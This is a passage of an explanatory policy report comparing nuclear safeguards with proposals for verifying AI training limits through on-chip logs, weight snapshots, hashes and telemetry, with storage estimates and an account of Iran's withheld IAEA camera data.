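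The first preparation assumes that most of the technical problem is solved. Baker acknowledges in an appendix that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". The history of nuclear arms control supports the claim that governments will let inspectors near valuable secrets under the right conditions, but it can't show that a chip log would work. Baker relies on Shavit's research for that.

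### How later papers used the comparison

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, looked for a precedent for each of ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres. They called the IAEA's tamper-evident seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail, and its site visits the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers. But the closest precedent they found for chips that automatically report forbidden use was Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which Shavit had also cited. The comparison with nuclear safeguards therefore applied mainly to inspections, as it had in Shavit's paper a year earlier.

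*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear verification mainly as a contrast to AI. It describes detectors that measured neutron radiation to distinguish missile types under the INF Treaty. Trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, but they have no comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

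### Borrowing and likeness

The table counts something as borrowed only if an author explicitly links it to nuclear practice.

| Safeguards element | Chip counterpart | Borrowed or only similar? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspects on behalf of its members | Group of governments tracks chips for others | Borrowed by Shavit |
| Undisclosed detection methods | Undisclosed tests for faked training records | Borrowed by Shavit |
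| Accounts of nuclear material | Accounts of chips and their locations | Borrowed by Baker |
| Cameras in nuclear plants | Cameras in chip factories and data centres | Borrowed by Baker; Shavit adopts them for factories |
| "Mailbox" declarations, with a holding period for material | Minimum time a site must hold chips before shipping them | Borrowed by Baker |
| Search for undeclared nuclear plants | Search for undeclared data centres | Borrowed by Shavit and Baker |
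| Tamper-evident seals | Inspection of chips for tampering | Precedent cited by Wasil and colleagues; Shavit cites chip research instead |
| Stored images and enrichment readings | Weight snapshots | Only similar |
| Yes-or-no result from the CEMO monitor | Pass-or-fail result from computers both sides trust | Only similar |
| State-of-health data | Remote attestation of firmware | Only similar |
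| Remote data transmission | Hashes sent to a central server | Only similar |

Similar functions don't always give the inspector the same information. The IAEA can learn from state-of-health data that a camera's storage is nearly full, but a chip could pass remote attestation even if its log were full.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Uranium leaves physical evidence whether or not the operator cooperates. Baker reports that inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Computation leaves no comparable residue in a data centre, and a log entry exists only if the firmware writes it.

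Large-scale computing does have physical effects. Wasil and colleagues point out that it uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat that satellites may detect. Inspectors could roughly estimate how many FLOP a data centre performed from its energy use, but such estimates may reveal only large violations and wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

The objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* applies more strongly to rules about harmful abilities than to limits on FLOP, which inspectors can enforce without understanding what a model can do. However, Shavit acknowledges that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. The link between 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and a bomb is much closer, even though critics cited by Baker think the IAEA's thresholds are too high by a factor of about two to eight. Better algorithms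 also reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so a FLOP limit would need regular revision.

Another difference is who controls the recorder. The IAEA chooses and tests its own cameras and seals, but with on-chip logs, the chip that does the work also records it. That chip belongs to the company or government under inspection, and the chipmaker writes its firmware.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes rely on equipment that isn't theirs. Under START I, the inspected country supplied some of the equipment, and inspectors could check it against calibration standards. Boyer and colleagues similarly considered using the operator's own scales at enrichment plants. Inspectors need to be able to test such equipment themselves. They can put a known weight on a scale, but a hidden flaw in a chip may not show up in any simple test. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and an owner could together build in a way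 to switch off the log, a particular concern when the owner is a powerful state. Shavit suggests that chipmakers use open-source security components so that suspicious governments can examine the design.

The log also has to be part of the chip's design, whereas the IAEA can install a camera in an old plant. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them.

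Inspections can expose secrets in both fields, but nuclear inspectors have some simple solutions. In New START inspections, the host country opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The hash plays a similar role for model weights. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the problem is harder to contain with AI, because better analysis helps inspectors both detect violations and infer more secrets from the same data. A workload summary that seems harmless today could reveal more once analysis improves, so chip owners have reason to resist detailed logs even if inspectors promise to look only for violations.

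Model weights can be copied, which undermines the accounting method at the centre of nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can detect missing uranium as a shortfall in the inventory, but copying a model creates no shortfall. Shavit and Baker avoid this problem by counting chips, which are expensive physical objects. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the level needed for efficient training. Baker considers this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, so AI may be easier to monitor in this respect.

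Counting chips doesn't help recover a model once someone has copied it, and Shavit's proposal doesn't cover the spread of trained models. The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. A finished model may be ready to use immediately, which would leave inspectors no comparable time to act.

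## What would a chip record, and how?

A chip could record the model in its memory or the work it does. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a weight snapshot, a copy of the chip's shard of the model's weights at one moment. Other researchers have studied workload summaries, which leave out the weights and record information such as operation counts or the amount of data that chips exchange. Snapshots are better evidence of which model a company trained, but summaries are much closer to what chips already measure.

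### Taking a weight snapshot

Each AI chip works alongside an ordinary processor, called the host, which gives it jobs and handles its files. In Shavit's design, a snapshot involves both:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The firmware copies the regions of memory that hold the weight shard and sends the copy to the host, which saves it in storage that the owner controls.
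3. The firmware computes a hash of the same regions, using the chip's own processing power to do this cheaply.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can change. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it first has to wait for the server to confirm receipt.

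The owner keeps the weights and must produce the shard that matches the hash if the inspector later asks for it. Storing the hash on the chip suits data centres cut off from the internet, while a hash stored on a distant server remains available if the chip is lost or destroyed.

Each snapshot uses some computing time. In Shavit's examples, a chip takes one every ten days on average, so a cluster of 10,000 chips takes about 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. Because the chips work in step, the other 9,999 may have to wait while one is frozen. If each pause lasted a second and no two overlapped, the training run would lose a little over 1% of its time. With one snapshot per chip per day, it would lose about 12%. Shavit thought owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, and wanted snapshots to be as rare as reliable detection allows.

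The timing has to be random because the owner controls everything else the chip does. If the firmware always took its snapshot at noon, the owner could load the weights of a harmless model at 11:59 and put the real ones back at 12:01. Shavit therefore has the firmware trigger a snapshot with the same tiny probability at every tick of the chip's clock, so the owner can't use the time since the last snapshot to predict the next one. If snapshots average one every ten days, a chip has about a 10% chance of taking at least one on a given day and a 95% chance over 30 days.

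An inspector's server could instead tell the chips when to take a snapshot, so fewer snapshots might be needed. But the signal would have to pass through the owner's network, and the owner could swap the weights before passing it on. Shavit left that problem open.

### Why one shard can identify a training run

A shard from one chip in 10,000 is a very small part of a model, but it is useful because it is almost certainly unique. Following Shavit's argument, suppose a shard had only a million values and the chip recorded only whether each was positive or negative. The number of possible records would still have about 300,000 digits, so two unrelated training runs would not produce the same one by chance. On its own, a shard doesn't show what the other shards contain, how many there are or what the model can do.

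The values also depend almost entirely on how the run began and what happened in it. A developer who repeats a run with the same starting weights, the same settings and the same data in the same order will get nearly the same shard, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. To lie about a snapshot, an owner would therefore have to invent a different training history that ends in exactly those values. Shavit thought it plausible that this would be very difficult, but did not prove it. Inspectors would compare the snapshot with the owner's training transcript, a record of the run's data, settings and checkpoints.

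Without that transcript, an inspector can't tell whether a shard came from a large run or a small one. Shavit therefore requires owners to keep transcripts for every run on the chips that inspectors sample, including runs far below any limit.

### Finding the weights in memory

During training, a chip's memory also holds the current batch of data, intermediate results and the next corrections to the weights. The firmware can read all of these only as numbers at various addresses, and different training programs arrange them differently.

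Shavit suggests that the chip could save the memory regions the owner says contain the weights, together with the compiled program. Inspectors could later compare the program with its source code to check whether the owner was telling the truth. This would be easier if common training libraries, such as PyTorch, arranged memory in a standard way. But source code is among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the owner may not want to show it to inspectors.

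A stricter option is to check the program before it runs. A server that the inspector trusts would confirm where the program keeps its weights and then sign the program, and the chip would refuse unsigned programs. Shavit compares this to Apple's App Store. A research team that changed its code ten times a day might need ten new signatures a day.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, proposed that the owner declare each job when loading it. The declaration would state whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where the weights and data are. Software on the chips would then check these claims against the code and the way data moves. For example, chips that train a model together repeatedly combine their results, and this step should involve the declared weights.

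An owner could still deliberately hide the weights. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem and point out that someone could encode a forbidden model in output that looks harmless. Copying the chip's entire memory would capture the weights wherever they were stored in it, but inspectors would still have to work out which numbers were the weights. The copy would also take more storage and might contain customers' private data.

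### Climate models and small users

A climate model has no weights to save, so the firmware also needs a way to determine when to take a snapshot. Shavit suggests that every chip could save occasional samples of its memory and code, whatever the job, for inspectors to interpret later. Alternatively, the software that compiles other kinds of programs could sign them as something other than AI training.

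Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. The owner could move the work to ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to training large models. For a physics simulation that stayed on AI chips, inspectors could pick two consecutive save points, rerun the calculation between them and check that the results agree. If the work isn't secret, the owner could show inspectors the code.

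Until such a method works, Shavit accepts that owners will have to exempt some of their chips from logging. The system could then show only that nobody broke the rules on the monitored chips. A company with 100,000 H100s that exempted a tenth of them would have 10,000 without logs, enough for the five-month run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier. Shavit expects inspectors to press owners to reduce the exempt share over time.

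Universities and small companies also need exemptions, because the paperwork could cost them more than the training. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so they can't work together on a large model, though inspectors would also need a way to confirm how the owner had connected them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers exempting whole sites based on the number and type of their chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across distant sites could let several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run. Instead of exempting small sites, they propose groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry generated text but not the updates that training requires. They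 might also slow permitted work with images or video.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and receives a score for each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many of the chips generate these attempts with the current weights, while others calculate the updates and send out the new weights.

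Weight snapshots can still work on the generating chips, since these hold the weights too. Shavit considered inference one of the easier cases for this reason. But a snapshot doesn't show whether the chip was generating text to train the model or answering customers' questions. Comparing two snapshots taken at different times might help, because a chip that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks, whereas a chip that supports a training run regularly receives new ones. Different weights wouldn't prove that the chip was supporting training, though, since a company can also change the model its customers use.

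The rule has to specify whether generating attempts counts as training. Suppose a company's run uses 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 70% of them go into generating attempts. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and everything counts, the company has broken the rule. If generation counts as inference, only 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP count as training, which is well below the limit.

Reinforcement learning also makes the history of a run harder to check. Shavit wanted the chip to log a hash of the training data before a run starts, so that owners couldn't invent different data later. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea to that case.

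### What workload summaries can show

The simplest workload summary is a count of the operations each chip performs. If the counts are accurate and cover every chip, their total sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. The total doesn't show what the operations were for, or whether they went into one model or twenty. It can also overstate the size of a run, because chips often recalculate a result instead of storing it. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. If a quarter of a run's 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations were repeats, the run would fall just below a limit of 10²⁶ required operations.

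Utilisation shows how busy the chip was, and together with a few other readings it can indicate the kind of work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including memory use, power, temperature and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine chip models. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise AI training. It was right 98.2% of the time and also caught most previously unseen attempts to disguise training.

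This works because training has to run the model and also work out how to change its weights. The second step takes about twice as many operations as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. The chips that generate attempts during reinforcement learning only run the model, so their readings should look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training types does not include reinforcement learning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference may become harder to separate as they grow more alike.

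The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. It classified each half-minute of activity separately, or 2,880 stretches a day, so a chip that never trained anything could produce about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were evenly spread. Inspectors would therefore have to look for training lasting hours or days. Even a perfect classifier couldn't determine whether the training was permitted. The readings contain no weights or data, but a competitor who saw them would learn when a company was training and for how long.

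Unlike a snapshot or an operation count, a record of communication could show which chips were working together. Chips that share a model exchange pieces of it in a regular pattern, and Rahman and Tajdari found that this traffic helped their classifier detect disguised training. An inspector who saw 10,000 chips exchanging data like this for months would have good reason to suspect one large run. The traffic would not show what model the chips were training or on what data, and a new training method that needed less communication might produce quite different traffic. The record could also reveal how the company divides its models between chips, which is useful to a rival.

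Finally, the chip could save a hash of each program it runs. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use activity logs to check that chips ran only licensed code. A matching hash would prove that the chip had loaded an approved program, but not how long it ran or what data it used. The same program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Baker and colleagues describe a trick in which the "training" program overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in its data. The hash reveals almost nothing about a program the inspector has never seen, but someone has to examine the code to find out whether that program is allowed.

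Summaries are more useful if they account for all of a company's computing. Baker and colleagues propose that each job's record include the number of chip-hours it used. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, and inspectors confirm what they were doing for 95% of a 147-day period. The remaining 5% is 73,500 chip-days, enough to train GPT-3 about 20 times but only a twentieth of what the 1.27 × 10²⁶ run requires. Inspectors could therefore rule out the large run without knowing what the chips did in the missing time, as long as they trusted the rest of the record.

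### One training run, recorded both ways

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company uses 10,000 H100s for 147 days to train one model with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It tells inspectors that it trained two models, one after the other, each with half that amount and therefore under the limit.

The workload summaries would show 147 days of training, with all 10,000 chips exchanging data and running the same program. The operations would add up to 1.27 × 10²⁶. All of this is consistent with both what really happened and the company's story. The company could easily make its story more convincing by arranging a short break in the middle of the training.

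Each chip would also have about 15 weight snapshots. An inspector might choose one from day 120, when, according to the company, the second model was about 46 days old. The company would have to show how a model with random starting weights could have reached exactly those values in 46 days, when the real one took 120. Shavit expected owners to try passing off one long run as several short ones. The proposed defence is to make every run start from weights generated by a known random procedure, so that owners can't present a half-trained model as the start of a new run.

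Summaries are better than snapshots at detecting short runs. The same 10,000 chips could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about nine hours. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days, only about 360 would take one during that time, so an inspector who picked a chip at random would have less than a 4% chance of finding any trace of the run. A summary with an entry every second would show the training on every chip, although it wouldn't identify the model.

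Snapshots and summaries would also expose different company secrets. A snapshot's hash reveals nothing by itself, but checking it means examining the weights, data and settings on computers that both sides trust. The summaries would immediately show that a very large project was under way, but not its contents. Shavit hoped researchers would find checks that were less precise but took fewer resources, which inspectors could use to decide when to run the more demanding ones. Inspectors might use summaries this way, for example to pick the months and groups of chips whose snapshots they should examine more closely.

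### What data-centre chips log in 2026

Every Nvidia data-centre chip since the Pascal generation, introduced in 2016, provides the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. These show what the chip is doing at that moment, and software on the host must save them to create a record. Taking the readings doesn't measurably slow the chip, but more detailed measurements can slow it a great deal. Rahman and Tajdari cite another monitoring method that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

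Nvidia also offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, which collects such readings from a whole data centre. When Nvidia announced the software, it described it as optional and said that customers would install it themselves to track power use, faults and how busy their chips were. The service is now generally available. A program on the host sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud, and remote attestation checks the chips' integrity. According to Converge Digest, the service is free, keeps historical reports and also covers the connections between chips. It supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

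Fleet Intelligence therefore collects several things that a workload summary would need. But it is a maintenance tool, and its readings are much like the state-of-health data that the IAEA's instruments send. An inspector would see the readings only if someone chose to share them. The owner could also fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the owner controls the software that reads the counters, so it could replay the readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one was running. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, found that even the H100 has no sealed log.

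Chipmakers have also worked on checking where chips are. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described an optional Nvidia feature that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. At the time of the report, Nvidia had shown the feature to customers privately but had not released it.

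| Feature | Status | Who would hold the record |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings of power, memory use and so on | Shipped | The owner, if its software saves them |
| Fleet Intelligence readings | Shipped, optional | Nvidia's cloud service |
| Attestation in Fleet Intelligence | Shipped for Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Nvidia's cloud service |
| Location estimate from signal delay | Demonstrated, but unreleased when reported | Nvidia |
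| Signed certificates of the code and data behind a model | Limited open-source version, according to Baker and colleagues | The owner, who would show them to inspectors |
| Weight snapshots | Proposed | The owner holds the weights; the chip or a trusted server holds the hash |

Lawmakers in the United States have focused on location because they want to stop companies from smuggling chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location checks a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced AI chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. It was still a bill in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor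 Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

Knowing that a chip is in Texas doesn't reveal what it is computing. A US executive order from October 2023 addressed this more directly by requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. Scher and Thiergart note that the European Union's AI Act also uses a FLOP threshold. A developer can work out the size of its run from ordinary business records, so a duty to report it doesn't by itself require the chips to keep a log.

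## Where would the records be kept, and how much space would they need?

Shavit's proposed design would create three stores of data: hashes, the weight snapshots they are computed from, and training transcripts. The hashes are tiny and would be kept on the chip or on a server that the inspector trusts. The snapshots and transcripts can fill petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and would stay with the chip owner. Inspectors would therefore depend on the company or government they were checking to keep most of the evidence safe. The IAEA accepted a similar arrangement in Iran in 2021, and it went badly.

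### Hashes need almost no room

Chips in Shavit's examples take a snapshot every ten days on average, which would be 36.5 a year. A SHA-256 hash of each snapshot takes up 32 bytes, so a chip would produce about 1.2 kilobytes of hashes a year. A year of hashes from 100,000 chips would total about 117 megabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

A usable log entry would also need a time, a serial number and perhaps a signature. If each entry took 150 bytes, a permanent memory of 64 kilobytes would take almost 12 years to fill, which is longer than most AI chips stay in use. Unlike the IAEA's camera cards, which can fill up between visits, the log wouldn't run out of space.

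Workload summaries take up much more space. Nine readings a second, at four bytes each, add up to about 1.1 gigabytes a year per chip and would fill the same 64 kilobytes in half an hour. The owner could keep the readings on its own disks while the chip stored one hash per hour of readings, which would take about 280 kilobytes a year. Inspectors would then rely on the owner for the readings, just as they would for the weights.

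### Full snapshots could fill hundreds of disks a month

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the firmware copied all of it at every snapshot, each chip would produce about 2.9 terabytes a year. A company with 100,000 of these chips would have to store another 24 petabytes a month, enough to fill 800 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

This is an upper bound for the H100 at that snapshot rate, because Shavit's firmware would copy only the regions of memory that hold the weights. The saving depends on how the developer splits the model across chips. The earlier example run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP is Shavit's projection for a model with a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. If the developer split each copy of the model across 500 chips, the run's 10,000 chips would hold 20 copies, each learning from different data. Each chip would hold 4 gigabytes of weights, a twentieth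 of its memory, so 100,000 chips would produce 1.2 petabytes a month instead of 24.

Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which came out in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so copying all of it would produce about 10.5 terabytes a year per chip, or 86 petabytes a month for 100,000 chips. The shards may grow too, because a developer can fit the same model on fewer chips. But each newer chip also does more work, so a training run of a given size needs fewer chips and produces fewer snapshots.

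The owner can't save space by deleting a snapshot and recreating it later, because repeating the training would give slightly different weights and the hash would no longer match.

### Training transcripts depend on the spacing of checkpoints

Checkpoints take up most of the space in a training transcript, and Shavit expected each one to need terabytes. If the developer uses Adam, a common training method that uses two running averages per weight to decide how far to adjust it, each checkpoint has to include those averages as well as the weights. Without the averages, an inspector couldn't restart the training from that point and get a similar result.

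For each weight, a common arrangement stores a two-byte working copy, a more precise four-byte copy, and the two averages at four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model.

The training data would take less space, at least for a model trained on text. By a standard rule of thumb, training uses about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the example run would use about 21 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, they would need about 85 terabytes, roughly the size of six checkpoints. Images and video would need far more space.

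The table shows what the 147-day run on 10,000 H100s would leave behind.

| Record | Size of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 32 bytes | 147,000 | 4.7 megabytes |
| Snapshots, weights only | 4 gigabytes | 147,000 | 0.6 petabytes |
| Snapshots, all memory | 80 gigabytes | 147,000 | 11.8 petabytes |
| Training data | 85 terabytes | 1 | 0.09 petabytes |
| Checkpoints, one a day | 14 terabytes | 147 | 2.1 petabytes |
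| Checkpoints, one an hour | 14 terabytes | 3,528 | 49 petabytes |

Hourly checkpoints would take up more space than everything else combined. Developers would have to keep the whole series, whereas to recover from a crash they need only the most recent checkpoints and can delete the rest.

Spacing checkpoints further apart saves disk space but makes each check slower. To test a transcript, inspectors would rerun the training between two neighbouring checkpoints on computers that both sides trust. If the original training used 10,000 chips and checkpoints were an hour apart, a trusted cluster of 500 similar chips would need 20 hours to rerun one interval. With daily checkpoints, it would need 20 days. The small differences caused by hardware would also have longer to build up, making it harder to tell them from signs of a false record.

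### Pausing one chip can hold up all the others

The previous section estimated that snapshots would take about 1% of a run's time, assuming that each pause lasted one second. The actual length depends mostly on how much data the chip has to copy. An H100 can send its host at most about 64 gigabytes a second, so copying all its memory takes at least 1.25 seconds, while a 4-gigabyte shard takes about a sixteenth of a second.

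With 10,000 chips taking 1,000 snapshots a day, full copies would hold up the run for about 21 minutes a day, or 1.4% of the time. Copies of the shards alone would hold it up for about a minute a day. On 100,000 chips training one model, full copies would hold up the run for up to 14% of the time and shard copies for about 0.7%.

Shavit expected the system's running costs to grow in proportion to total computing. In a synchronised run, the chip time lost to pauses could grow faster than that, because ten times as many chips would cause ten times as many pauses, and each pause would leave ten times as many chips waiting.

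The firmware could shorten the wait by quickly copying the shard to a spare part of the chip's own memory, letting training resume, and then hashing and sending the copy in the background. Copying 4 gigabytes would take only a few thousandths of a second. The firmware would have to stop the owner's program from changing the copy until the hash was finished. If all the chips took their snapshots at the same moment, they would also share one pause instead of waiting for each other thousands of times. But that requires a common signal, which an owner could hold back while it swapped the weights.

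### How long the owner would have to keep everything

Shavit wants owners to keep transcripts until the inspector has examined them, but doesn't set a fixed period. In the worked examples, the goal is to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, though Shavit accepts that this could take another 30 days if the run didn't start at the beginning of a monitoring period. For the 147-day run, that implies keeping transcripts for at least 207 days, or almost seven months.

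The owner has to keep the transcript from the first day of training, because an inspector who finds a snapshot from the last week can't check its history without the steps that led up to it. If the owner later trains the finished model further, it would presumably have to keep the old transcript even longer. Shavit wants every run to start from known random weights, so the further training would count as a continuation of the old run.

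An agreement would probably need an explicit date after which owners may delete their records. Inspectors would sample only some of the chips, so a rule to keep records "until inspected" could mean keeping most of them forever.

Seven months of full-memory snapshots from 100,000 H100s would come to about 168 petabytes, or 5,600 of the 30-terabyte drives. Snapshots of the weights alone would need about 280 drives. Either would be a small expense for a company that had bought 100,000 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Storage is therefore unlikely to make the scheme impractical, although frequent checkpoints and backup copies could multiply the cost.

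### Hashes on the chip or on a server

Chips that store their own hashes can work without a network connection. Between inspections, the owner would report the hashes, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. Inspectors would then read a random sample of chips to check that the owner had left nothing out.

If a chip burns or disappears before its owner has reported its hashes, the hashes are lost. Shavit proposes an investigation if an owner says it has lost many chips. That seems reasonable, but the investigators would have no log to examine.

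Storing the hashes on a server keeps them out of the owner's reach. The traffic is negligible, at about 10,000 short messages a day from 100,000 chips, but the connection has to be very reliable, because a chip can't resume work until the server replies. In a run on 10,000 chips, the server has to reply to one of them every 86 seconds on average. If the network or the server failed, the whole run would probably stop within a few minutes.

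This would let whoever operates the server halt the owner's training by not replying. A government might refuse the scheme for that reason alone, especially if a rival had a say in how the server was run. As a compromise, a chip could store a few unsent hashes and keep working for, say, a week before it had to reach the server.

The server would also need a way to tell a chip with no snapshots to send from one that the owner had disconnected. Because snapshots come at random, about 5% of chips would take none in a given 30 days. In a cluster of 10,000, about 500 chips would send nothing for that reason alone. Regular status messages, like the state-of-health data that IAEA equipment sends each night, would make disconnected chips easier to spot.

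The owner keeps the snapshots and transcripts, wherever the hashes are stored. Inspectors can use a hash to prove that the owner has produced the wrong file, but not to recover a missing one. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do with missing accounts. But disks sometimes fail, so inspectors would need a rule for how many lost snapshots to excuse. An owner that lost one in 1,000 would be missing 147 from the example run.

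### Iran kept the recordings

Until February 2021, Iran allowed more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back sanctions, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring. Two days before the cut-off, Iran and the IAEA agreed to continue some of it for up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

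Iran's atomic energy organisation explained the terms in a statement carried by the state broadcaster Press TV (2021). The equipment would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran and the IAEA would not see them. Iran would hand the data over if the sanctions were lifted within three months, and erase them otherwise. IranWire reported that the cameras covered by the deal sent nothing directly to Vienna.

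When the three months ended, Iran agreed to keep the data for another month, until 24 June, instead of erasing them. After that, the IAEA received only informal signs that the equipment was still running. The agency normally services equipment within three months if it doesn't regularly send data to Vienna, but that limit passed in late August without a visit.

Meanwhile, Iran had reported an incident on 23 June at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and had removed the IAEA's four cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was in pieces, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage devices from three cameras and sealed them without looking at the contents. The fourth camera's recording unit and storage device were missing. An Iranian official quoted in Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at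 Iran’s Nuclear Site* said that a sabotage attack had destroyed the storage device, but the IAEA had no recording to check what happened.

On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory cards. The used cards would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals. According to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi called the deal a stopgap. The IAEA reported that inspectors serviced the equipment later that month everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away.

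The IAEA and Iran didn't agree on new cameras at Karaj until December. The IAEA first had to give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to examine (Brown, 2021). Even after installing the new cameras, the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

At other sites, the recordings existed, but the IAEA couldn't use them. In 2022, Iran set up machines for making centrifuge parts at a new workshop in Isfahan, and the agency installed cameras there. According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy said the agency would not get the memory cards until the nuclear deal was back in force. Without them, the agency couldn't tell whether production had begun.

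### The gap that the IAEA could not close

In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data, but only if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks. By November, the gap in monitoring had lasted five months.

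The stored data alone would not have been enough. In September 2022, the IAEA said that it would have to establish whether the recordings were complete and accurate, and that Iran would have to supply full records for the period without cameras. Even then, the agency expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) pointed out that inspectors would also have about a year and a half of footage to review.

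By May 2025, before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) had concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of heavy water, uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment), centrifuges, and two main centrifuge components. Iran might have made centrifuges that inspectors had never counted, and a country with spare centrifuges can install them at a secret site.

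The attacks in June 2025 then interrupted the record of the enriched uranium itself. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. At 60%, that amount contains about ten times the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the agency uses as a planning figure. Inspectors could measure this uranium again if they were given access, but they can't go back and watch a workshop make parts in 2021.

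Some of the old recordings may also be gone. In June 2022, inspectors left cameras and data under seal at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan. The attacks three years later hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. It is unclear whether the recordings were still there and, if so, whether they survived.

In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree, and new American and Israeli attacks began later that month. In June, the agency told its board that it could not give any information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or on how many centrifuges the country had.

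There was little progress by late 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a plant in Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let inspectors visit. The Associated Press reported that Iran said it couldn't discuss monitoring while under military threat. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that a week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

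### Lost and withheld records

The IAEA's seals could show whether someone had interfered with a memory card, but they couldn't make Iran hand it over or keep it safe from an explosion. Chip hashes have the same weakness. If a fire destroyed the disks that hold a company's snapshots, the hashes on the server would still prove that each chip had something in its memory at a certain time, but inspectors couldn't find out what.

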